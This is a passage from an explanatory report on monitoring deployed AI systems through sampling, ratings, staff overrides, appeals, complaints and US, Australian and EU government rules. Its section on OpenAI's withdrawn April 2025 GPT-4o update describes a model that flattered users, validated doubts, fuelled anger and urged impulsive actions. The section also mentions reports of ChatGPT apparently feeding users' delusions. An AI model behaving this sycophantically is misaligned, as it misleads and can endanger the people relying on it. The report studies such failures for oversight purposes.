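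The office would do better to collect a month's real letters and have caseworkers who read the language decide the claims. With 200 letters and 85% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 5 points. If the office uses a model judge to score replies, it must check the judge again in the new language, because a judge that agrees with experts in English may not agree with them in another language. *Evaluation and Monitoring* adds a step for language models, in which experts in the field try to make the system produce harmful answers. In a new country, at least some of those experts should know the local rules and services, or they may not notice when a confident answer applies only to the old country.

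### The cost for small organisations

Small organisations may reasonably object that they lack the resources for all this testing. If checking a claim takes half an hour, checking the second office's sample of 500 would take 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one caseworker's time. A 2025 study of 2,425 US hospitals found that 61% had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do so.

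A smaller test is still useful. Checking about 165 claims would give the second office an 80% chance of detecting that accuracy was 84% rather than the 90% it had predicted, though this would be too few for reliable results by group. Shadow mode can reduce the work further because caseworkers already decide every claim. A second person could review only the claims where the caseworker's decision differs from the system's hidden draft, perhaps 80 to 100 out of 500. The office should add a few claims where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

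Organisations can also share the work, as two recent sepsis studies show. At Mass General Brigham, one team evaluated the model for the whole group, including two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Those two hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases between them, so neither could have learned much alone. Wong and colleagues instead used a common method at four separate health systems. Each system analysed its own data, and no patient records left any site. All four were large, however, and an independent rural hospital may have nobody who can run the analysis.

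An outside assurance service could supply that expertise, and a shared registry could collect the results so that a clinic can look up those from similar hospitals. These would probably be informative, because the model's performance in the nine-hospital study varied with the kind of patients each hospital treated. The registry would need to record the mix of patients, the definition of ground truth and the alert level with each score. A clinic would still need a small sample of its own, because the registry could not reveal a local fault such as the wrongly extracted emergency visits in Singh and colleagues' study.

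The Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group, has standardised a "model card" on which a developer states a tool's intended population, known limits and results by group. The card is free to the clinic and may immediately show that nobody has tested the tool on patients like the clinic's. But the evidence on the card comes from the developer, and Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model would have looked reassuring there.

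Published results help only if organisations act on them. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, found outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan results appeared. Some of them may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, as it did at a few sites. To switch, the rest would have to train the second model on local data and choose a new alert level, the work that small hospitals find hardest to afford.

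## User reports, staff overrides, complaints and appeals

A random check of live claims counts only the errors that a caseworker can find in a file. It will not show that claimants misread a letter, or reveal a new kind of error that nobody thought to look for. People who use a system or are affected by its decisions often notice such failures first. Dai, Raji and colleagues call these failures "unknown unknowns" in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), and argue that evaluation after release must draw on individual experience. But people report only some of the failures they encounter, and many factors other than the system affect how many they report.

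### Six channels

| Channel | Who notices the failure | Usual reason to report | What the record holds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Chatbot user | Strong approval or annoyance | Thumbs up or down | The reason, and errors the user did not notice |
| Free-text report | Caseworker or other user | An odd, repeated or serious error | A description in the reporter's words | Errors that staff fix without comment |
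| Override | Caseworker | Disagreement with the draft | The draft, the decision and sometimes a reason | Wrong drafts that staff accept |
| Complaint | Claimant, relative or adviser | Hardship, delay or a sense of unfairness | The claimant's account and the reply | People who doubt that complaining will help |
| Appeal | Claimant | Money at stake and some hope of winning | A fresh decision on the case | Uncontested refusals, and errors in claimants' favour |
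| Incident report | Staff, companies or journalists | Serious harm or a legal duty | An account of one event | Small errors and near misses |

Appeals are the most informative feedback for the benefits office because each one ends with someone deciding the claim again. They are also slow, so the office should count each appeal under the month of the original decision.

Who collects the reports also matters. A developer knows when each update went out and can fix the system, but can also ignore the reports. An outside body, such as a charity, can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but knows little beyond what people send it. Rao and colleagues found that organisations share too little information about incidents, and listed the burden of monitoring on users as an open question.

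### Ratings and written reports

Users rarely rate an AI system's replies. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, users rated about 0.6% of replies, in 2% of conversations. The study instead inferred satisfaction from what developers typed next, and could do so for about 67% of conversations. However, an annoyed follow-up can have causes other than a model error. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two possible ones, a badly written request and a model's refusal to help.

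People who leave ratings are not typical users, so an approval rate alone doesn't measure how often a chatbot answers well. Suppose the benefits office runs a chatbot that answers well in 9,000 of 10,000 conversations. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rate it, the office gets 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, or 47% approval. It would get the same approval rate from a chatbot that answered well only 47% of the time if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond.

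In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and reweight the ratings by each topic's share of all conversations, much as the office reweighted its benchmark by type of claim. This corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within every topic, so their best model also uses a rough prior estimate of how response rates differ. They tested it on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for the truth and simulating the user ratings. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points and the best model by 4 to 13. Models without good prior information were wrong by 22 to 33 points, little better than the plain average.

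Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the prior information from the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That balance also depends on how good the system is, as the chatbot example shows. A safer method is to check a random sample of conversations and see which of those users left a rating.

Written reports are rarer still but, unlike a thumbs-down, can point to a cause. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 feedback entries about Hyperscribe, the clinical documentation tool. One clinician reported that a note had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced the error to vague instructions about telling speakers apart.

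The share of feedback entries reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the tool's maker, attribute this to their fixes. They may be right, but the figure is a share of feedback, not of notes, so it would also fall if frustrated clinicians stopped sending feedback.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training on ratings can also make a system worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, tending to please people at the expense of good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

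OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good before release. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests, which compare their responses with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

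User ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings probably amplified the shift. The A/B tests also relied partly on ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

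OpenAI reversed the release quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal was complete after about five.

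Few faults would come to light so quickly. Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy affected users of every kind and produced funny or alarming screenshots, which spread on social media. They contrast this with accounts on Reddit of people whose delusions ChatGPT appeared to feed. Many of those cases had gone on for weeks, and OpenAI had published no comparable response when Dai and colleagues wrote. An error in a regional benefit supplement would be even less likely to spread online.

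### Whether staff overrides identify errors

Caseworkers see every draft, and an override leaves a record without anyone filling in a form. But the number of overrides depends on the staff as well as the system. The first two rows of this table use the attentive and rushed caseworkers from the earlier example, and the third doubles the number of wrong drafts:

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Overrides |
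|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive staff | 500 | 400 | 95 | 495 |
| Rushed staff | 500 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Rushed staff, twice the errors | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 290 |

The system is wrong twice as often in the third row as in the first, yet staff override it 41% less. A manager who watched only the override rate would think the system had improved.

Some of the best evidence that overrides can catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children, but a software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 10,946 calls and compared them with what the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. If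 the displayed score was too low, they still tended to send the case for investigation.

The workers did less well when the fault removed a flag that required a supervisor's approval to close a case, and investigated somewhat fewer of those cases than they should have. The fault also did not affect cases at random, so workers may have been responding to other features of the affected cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the first version of the study, notes that the correct family history was still in the county's data system, so workers also had good independent information. A caseworker who saw only the draft would have much less information.

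Research on bail judges is less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large US city where an algorithm recommends whether to release defendants before trial. It compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked and used it well.

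Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a judge's override rate did not indicate whether the overrides were good. These results rely on extrapolation because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Overrides can also vary with personal characteristics. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

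Hospital staff have long overridden software alerts, many of which follow fixed rules and involve no AI. Staff at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, and clinicians may then miss a warning that matters, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains.

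An override also does not necessarily mean disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The list of reasons had no option for a wrong recommendation, so doctors with that objection had to choose "other" or write a comment.

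Overrides are therefore useful as a list of cases to examine, but not as a count of errors. In the table, about 81% of the attentive staff's overrides corrected an error, compared with 51% of the rushed staff's. The benefits office could add "the draft is wrong" and "new information arrived" to its list of reasons. It could also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of the overridden claims without seeing the draft or the first caseworker's decision.

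### Appeals that never arrive

The number of appeals against wrongful refusals is a product of two quantities:

appeals = wrongful refusals × share of those claimants who appeal

If the office wrongly refuses 300 people in a month and 10% of them appeal, it receives 30 appeals. Suppose errors then double to 600, but the appeal rate halves to 5%, perhaps because a local advice charity has closed or a new letter mentions the right to appeal on its last page. The office still receives 30 appeals, so the number of appeals doesn't reveal the increase in errors.

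To find the wrongful refusals that nobody contests, the office can check a random sample of the refusals without an appeal:

wrongful refusals = successful appeals + (share of sampled refusals that were wrong × number of refusals without an appeal)

Suppose the office refuses 2,000 claims in each month, and that only wrongly refused people appeal and all of them win. That leaves 1,970 refusals without an appeal, of which a caseworker checks 200:

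| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 300 | 600 |
| Share who appeal | 10% | 5% |
| Appeals | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals found in the sample of 200 | 27 | 58 |
| Estimated wrongful refusals | 296 | 601 |

The margins of error are about 95 refusals before the change and 125 after it, small enough to show that the number has risen. The office can also use the sample to estimate the appeal rate, both overall and separately for people who are disabled, have little English or lack an adviser. If one group appeals far less often than others when wrongly refused, the office needs to make appealing easier for that group as well as fix the system.

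### Turning reports into rates

An office can use a complaint or appeal as evidence about the AI system only if it knows that the system handled the case. Claimants usually can't tell the office this, because the decision letter may not mention AI. The office's software should copy three facts from the case record into the complaint or appeal file: whether the system drafted the decision, which version it was, and whether a caseworker changed the draft. Even a large organisation can fail to record AI involvement. The US veterans' health system, for example, had no category for AI in its patient-safety reports.

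The next step is to divide the number of complaints by the number of uses. If complaints about AI-drafted decisions rise from 40 to 60 a month while the number of those decisions rises from 4,000 to 10,000, the complaint rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per 1,000. The office can compare this with the rate for decisions made without AI, as long as the claims are of the same type.

Grouping similar reports can reveal a shared fault. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments about AI tools that write up notes from recorded appointments in a US hospital system. Software turned each comment into an embedding and grouped comments with similar meanings. The researchers then removed groups unrelated to safety, such as feature requests, and grouped the rest again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

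Doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. This figure doesn't measure how often the tool made errors, because doctors may correct a note without reporting it, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented at all. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments. Many other comments, about sleep medicine, seemed to come mainly from a single specialist, so they did not show that the tool was especially bad in that field. Counting the people who report a problem, as well as the reports, would guard against mistaking one doctor's comments for a widespread problem.

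Organisations can also collect reports for years without looking for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in them. US health agencies, by contrast, continually search reports of vaccine side effects for any that are unusually common.

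### Testing whether one group reports more than expected

Reports can reveal unequal treatment even if nobody knows how many failures go unreported. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system:

over-representation = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users

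Self-employed people make 10% of the claims at the benefits office. If they send in 25% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. They might just be readier to complain, so the method needs an assumption about reporting. Let b be the most by which the group's number of reports per harmful event could exceed the average. Then

group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ over-representation ÷ b

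If self-employed people send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrong decision as the average claimant, their risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2 times the average. The office can test this after every complaint with the betting method described earlier, using a stricter alarm level to account for the number of groups being tested.

Dai and colleagues ran the betting test on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Set to flag any group whose share of reports was more than twice its share of vaccinations, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Studies confirming that young men were most at risk appeared later. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and someone monitoring reports at the time would have had to watch for many.

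Another simulation modelled reports from people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage, to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. At a threshold of 1.2 times a group's share of applicants, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of about 400 to 640 reports, depending on the assumptions about who reports. The groups it flagged first had a true risk about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. At a threshold of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, so a small office would have to start with a low threshold.

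The test can miss a group that rarely complains. Suppose self-employed people suffer 150 of the office's 500 errors but report only 3% of them, while everyone else reports 10% of theirs. Self-employed people would send about 11% of the reports, close to their 10% share of claims, and the office would see no sign that they were three times as likely as the average claimant to suffer an error. The test would also miss a fault that doubled errors for everyone, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same.

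### What reports from self-driving cars can measure

Reports become even harder to interpret when people use them to compare systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in automated driving. Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report their mileage and any disengagements, when the car leaves automated mode or a person takes over. A federal order also requires companies to report certain crashes. Both sets of reports help regulators notice problems, but neither can show on its own which company's cars are safer.

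One reason is that companies drive in different places. In this invented example, company A's cars have fewer disengagements than company B's on both kinds of road:

| Disengagements per 10,000 miles | Motorways | City streets | Share of miles in cities | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 5 | 80% | 4.2 |
| Company B | 2 | 8 | 10% | 2.6 |

Company B still has the better overall figure, because it does most of its driving on motorways. A disengagement does not necessarily indicate danger, since a cautious safety driver may take over early and often. The federal crash reports include no mileage, some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. A company with better sensors and data links may also seem to have more crashes, because it can find out more about them.

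Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the claim someone wants to make, then specify which outcome would support it, how many chances that outcome had to occur, which conditions the claim covers and how events come to be recorded. Theirs is a position paper with no new safety data, and they accept that operational reports are valuable for finding faults. The California figures could reasonably prompt company A to investigate its city driving, even though they cannot be used to rank the two companies.

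Better comparisons depend on data that usually only the operator holds. A study of Waymo's driverless cars used the company's records of 7.14 million miles to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. But an operator has an interest in the result, and may choose which events count and what to compare them with. The benefits office is in the same position with its appeals. If it published the number of AI-drafted decisions and the mix of claims alongside its appeal figures, an outside analyst could at least calculate the appeal rates.

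## Monitoring and feedback in government deployments

Written rules require many government agencies to monitor the AI systems they use. In the United States, most federal agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses and report on the safeguards for the riskier ones, so outsiders can compare the rules with what agencies say they have done. Auditors have examined two departments, Veterans Affairs and Defense, more closely.

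### The US rules in memorandum M-25-21

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies, set out the main federal rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21. The memorandum replaced a 2024 one from the Biden administration. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safeguards.

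Those safeguards apply to *high-impact AI*, whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding requests for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must document this for the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

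If the invented benefits office were a US federal agency, its system would probably count as high-impact even though a caseworker issues every decision. The office might object that the caseworker's own reading of the file is the principal basis for the decision, but whether that is true depends on how carefully caseworkers check the drafts. In the earlier example, attentive staff let through 20% of the wrong drafts and rushed staff let through 80%. The same system, under the same written procedure, could therefore have little influence on decisions one month and determine most of them the next. OMB does not require agencies to measure how much staff rely on a system before classifying its use.

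Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, if necessary by querying a supplier's system and observing its outputs |
| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with a schedule for reassessment and a review by someone outside the development team |
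| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and human review after deployment, and action on any problems |
| Training | Periodic training for operators, specific to the system |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate |

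Agencies must conduct "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". This monitoring must be able to reveal "unforeseen circumstances" and later changes to the system, its data or the setting where people use it. The requirement is broad enough to cover input drift, concept drift and a supplier's unannounced changes to a model. Agencies must also "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback" and take that feedback into account in decisions about the AI. OMB suggests usability tests, comment forms, post-transaction surveys and public hearings.

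OMB sets no testing interval, sample size or accuracy threshold. An office that checked 20 claims a year could argue that it had carried out periodic human review. If 5% of its drafts were wrong, it would find no errors in 36% of years (0.95^20). If the error rate doubled to 10%, it would still find none in 12% of years.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. There are two formal exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. Even then, the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system on the grounds that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer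 must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

### Australian and European rules

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has a technical standard for government AI, in which *Statement 38* sets out twelve criteria that agencies "must" meet. They have to test systems periodically after deployment, track performance and drift against predefined metrics, and assess whether human oversight works. The DTA suggests watching staff use the system, because this may reveal more than a survey. It also advises checking whether some groups are not using the system at all, which complaints and appeals would probably not reveal.

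The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* recommends alerts and a feedback loop but does not require them. It recommends that agencies define the threshold and recipients for each level of alert, and that they have a decision matrix showing which part of a system needs an update, such as the model or the documents it searches. In the benefits office, such a matrix would have directed staff to the outdated guidance after the April rule change. An Australian agency could meet the compulsory criteria with regular measurements and a procedure for incidents, yet have no routine for turning smaller findings into improvements.

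The European Union's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between developer and deployer. The developer must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The deployer must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and must suspend its use and notify the developer and the authorities if it may present a serious risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the newsletter *Daily Briefing* (2026) reported in May that the date had moved to December 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well European agencies comply.

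### What US agencies had done by the deadline

Federal AI use was growing quickly as the deadline approached. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in their 2025 inventories, 69% more than a year earlier. They classed 445 of these uses as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

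AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the agencies' answers in OMB's combined file for 2025. These are some of the results for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
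| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Agencies reported established monitoring for only 9% of the 445 high-impact uses. They did not necessarily break the rules for the other 91%, because the 445 include systems that agencies had not yet deployed, and an agency that left a field blank may still have done the monitoring. Veterans Affairs (VA) and Justice reported 329 of the uses, so the totals depend heavily on those two departments. The file may not include updates that agencies published later.

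At the Department of Justice, none of the FBI's nine high-impact AI uses had a completed impact assessment as the deadline approached, and monitoring was still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31 in 2025*.

After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had put every practice in place and had paused or discontinued uses that fell short. VA had filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in development and the independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update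 nor responded to FedScoop.

Homeland Security published its update in July. It had filled in most of the missing information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that reduced what the department had to do or disclose. The table combines some of them with changes at other agencies:

| Agency | Use | Change |
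|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Records management | High-impact to not high-impact |
| Customs and Border Protection | Mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to not high-impact, with no reason given and the safeguard entries erased |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Licence plate capture and analysis | Back to a pilot after becoming operational in September 2025, with the safeguard entries removed |
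| Transportation Security Administration | Screening tool called "Answer Engine" | Up to high-impact, with safeguards described but an appeal process marked "not applicable" |

Some of these decisions may be correct, since an office assistant that summarises emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights. Homeland Security did explain one downgrade, saying that a visa database tool served only as an advanced search function. Without such an explanation, an outsider cannot tell a corrected classification from an attempt to avoid the rules.

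Reclassification can also make compliance look better without any new monitoring. Suppose an agency has 50 high-impact uses and 30 of them comply, a rate of 60%. If it reclassifies ten of the others and labels five more as pilots, the rate rises to 30 out of 35, or 86%. Analysts can detect this by following the same named systems from one inventory to the next. Brookings did this for more than 1,000 uses it could match between 2024 and 2025. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025.

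Later in the year, it was still unsettled which uses count as high-impact. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring policy, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses, so the advice depends on how much the AI's output influences the choice of candidate. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration concluded that the agency, which had not identified any high-impact uses, needed better classifications for them.

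Classification also affects what the public can find out. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies do not have to list a use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually unless it is high-impact. For other uses, they only have to certify that these exist. A general chatbot that an agency considers low-risk may therefore have no entry of its own, even if thousands of staff use it for different purposes.

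### Veterans Affairs: chat tools used for clinical notes

VA's inspector general found such a gap in the department's health system. Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), clinicians used them to write notes and summarise patients' care without the safeguards that VA applied to a similar product.

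That product, Ambient AI Scribe, listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. VA classed it as high-impact and applied the seven practices. A clinician could get much the same draft by pasting a transcript into a chat tool, but VA had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, so the practices did not apply to them. VA's high-impact list did not include this use of chat tools when it reported in April that it had complied with OMB's rules.

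VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the chat tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an application in which staff shared prompts with colleagues. It held 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. These counts don't measure how much of the tools' use was clinical, because staff may share their most elaborate prompts and never upload simple requests. VA did not review the shared prompts or test them for errors.

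The inspectors did not measure errors in VA's own notes. They cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.5% of AI-written clinical text was invented, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Treated as a rate per sentence, that is 0.015 × 0.44 = 0.0066. A note of 20 sentences would then contain at least one major invention about one time in eight:

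1 − (1 − 0.0066)^20 ≈ 0.12

Errors probably cluster in certain notes, which would lower that figure, and a clinician may catch them before signing. VA's rate could also be higher or lower, since it depends on the model and the prompt. VA could have learned its rate only by checking a sample of its own notes.

VA's system for reporting patient-safety incidents could not reliably show whether AI had contributed to them. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. That is very weak evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record showed that a chat tool had drafted a note. A safety manager who investigated a wrong dose would probably file it as a medication error, even if an AI-written note had contributed to it. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the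 inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

In 2025 the safety center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the two reached no formal decision. The center had met only once about AI with the office responsible for digital health, and VA's AI leaders had not involved it when they introduced the chat tools.

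VA's leaders explained their light oversight by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing that each user was responsible for checking the output. They also wanted staff to have access quickly and thought some safeguards impractical. One leader described the official guidance as being to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, but M-25-21 also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The inspectors rejected the comparison with search engines because a chat tool writes new text, which can go straight into a patient's record.

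However, not every use of the tools was high-impact. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, and judged this use not high-impact because they did not base decisions on its output. Classification therefore has to depend on the task, and a department that classifies a general chat tool only once, when buying it, will probably misclassify some of its uses.

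The inspectors published a preliminary warning in January 2026, and VA began to act before the full review appeared. It gave the safety center a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise AI-related incidents. VA has promised guidance by April 2027, 15 months after the warning, on which clinical uses are acceptable, with performance tests before deployment, ongoing monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. The department did not announce that it would suspend clinical use in the meantime.

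A new category will help only if the person filing a report knows that AI was involved. Staff can copy text from a chat window into a record without any sign of its source. VA could ask clinicians to mark notes that contain such text, then have other clinicians compare a random sample with the original transcripts. It would also need to check some unmarked notes, since staff will sometimes forget to mark them.

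### Defence: plans to monitor and the staff to do it

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and the Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The department has its own policy, Responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined that policy in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

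GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, such as the military services, about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not.

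GAO cautioned that these answers do not show how common such gaps are across the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The survey ran in summer 2025, so some answers may have changed. A respondent who said monitoring would take place was describing a plan, and GAO's question did not establish whether anyone had compared outputs with ground truth or what they had found.

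Staffing is another reason for doubt. The department's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the division was being restructured. The council that coordinates the policy across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

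Some components may lack the tools or information to monitor AI systems even if they have the staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' models offered too little visibility into their data and algorithms. Evaluators can still test a closed model through its outputs, but they need suitable test cases and a secure place to run them.

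The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for defence benchmarks would require suppliers to test AI systems before the defence department awarded a contract. The department would repeat the tests throughout a system's life to detect drift. The tests would use conditions from particular regions, since a system that identifies vehicles well in Europe might do worse in the Pacific. They would cover accuracy, speed under pressure, resistance to deliberate manipulation and compliance with rules of engagement. A central repository would store the results so that the department could compare versions of a model and reuse tests for similar operations.

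The proposal also includes tests of people and AI working together. It cites a US research programme on AI for air combat. Test pilots in the programme could override the system and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that a benchmark of the AI alone would not have revealed.

The benchmarks may lack ground truth after a military operation, and an opponent may change its equipment or tactics to deceive the system. A benefits office has these problems to a lesser degree. Simulated cases can test only for deceptions that the evaluators think of. The proposal presents no trial of whether repeated benchmarks would have caught real failures.

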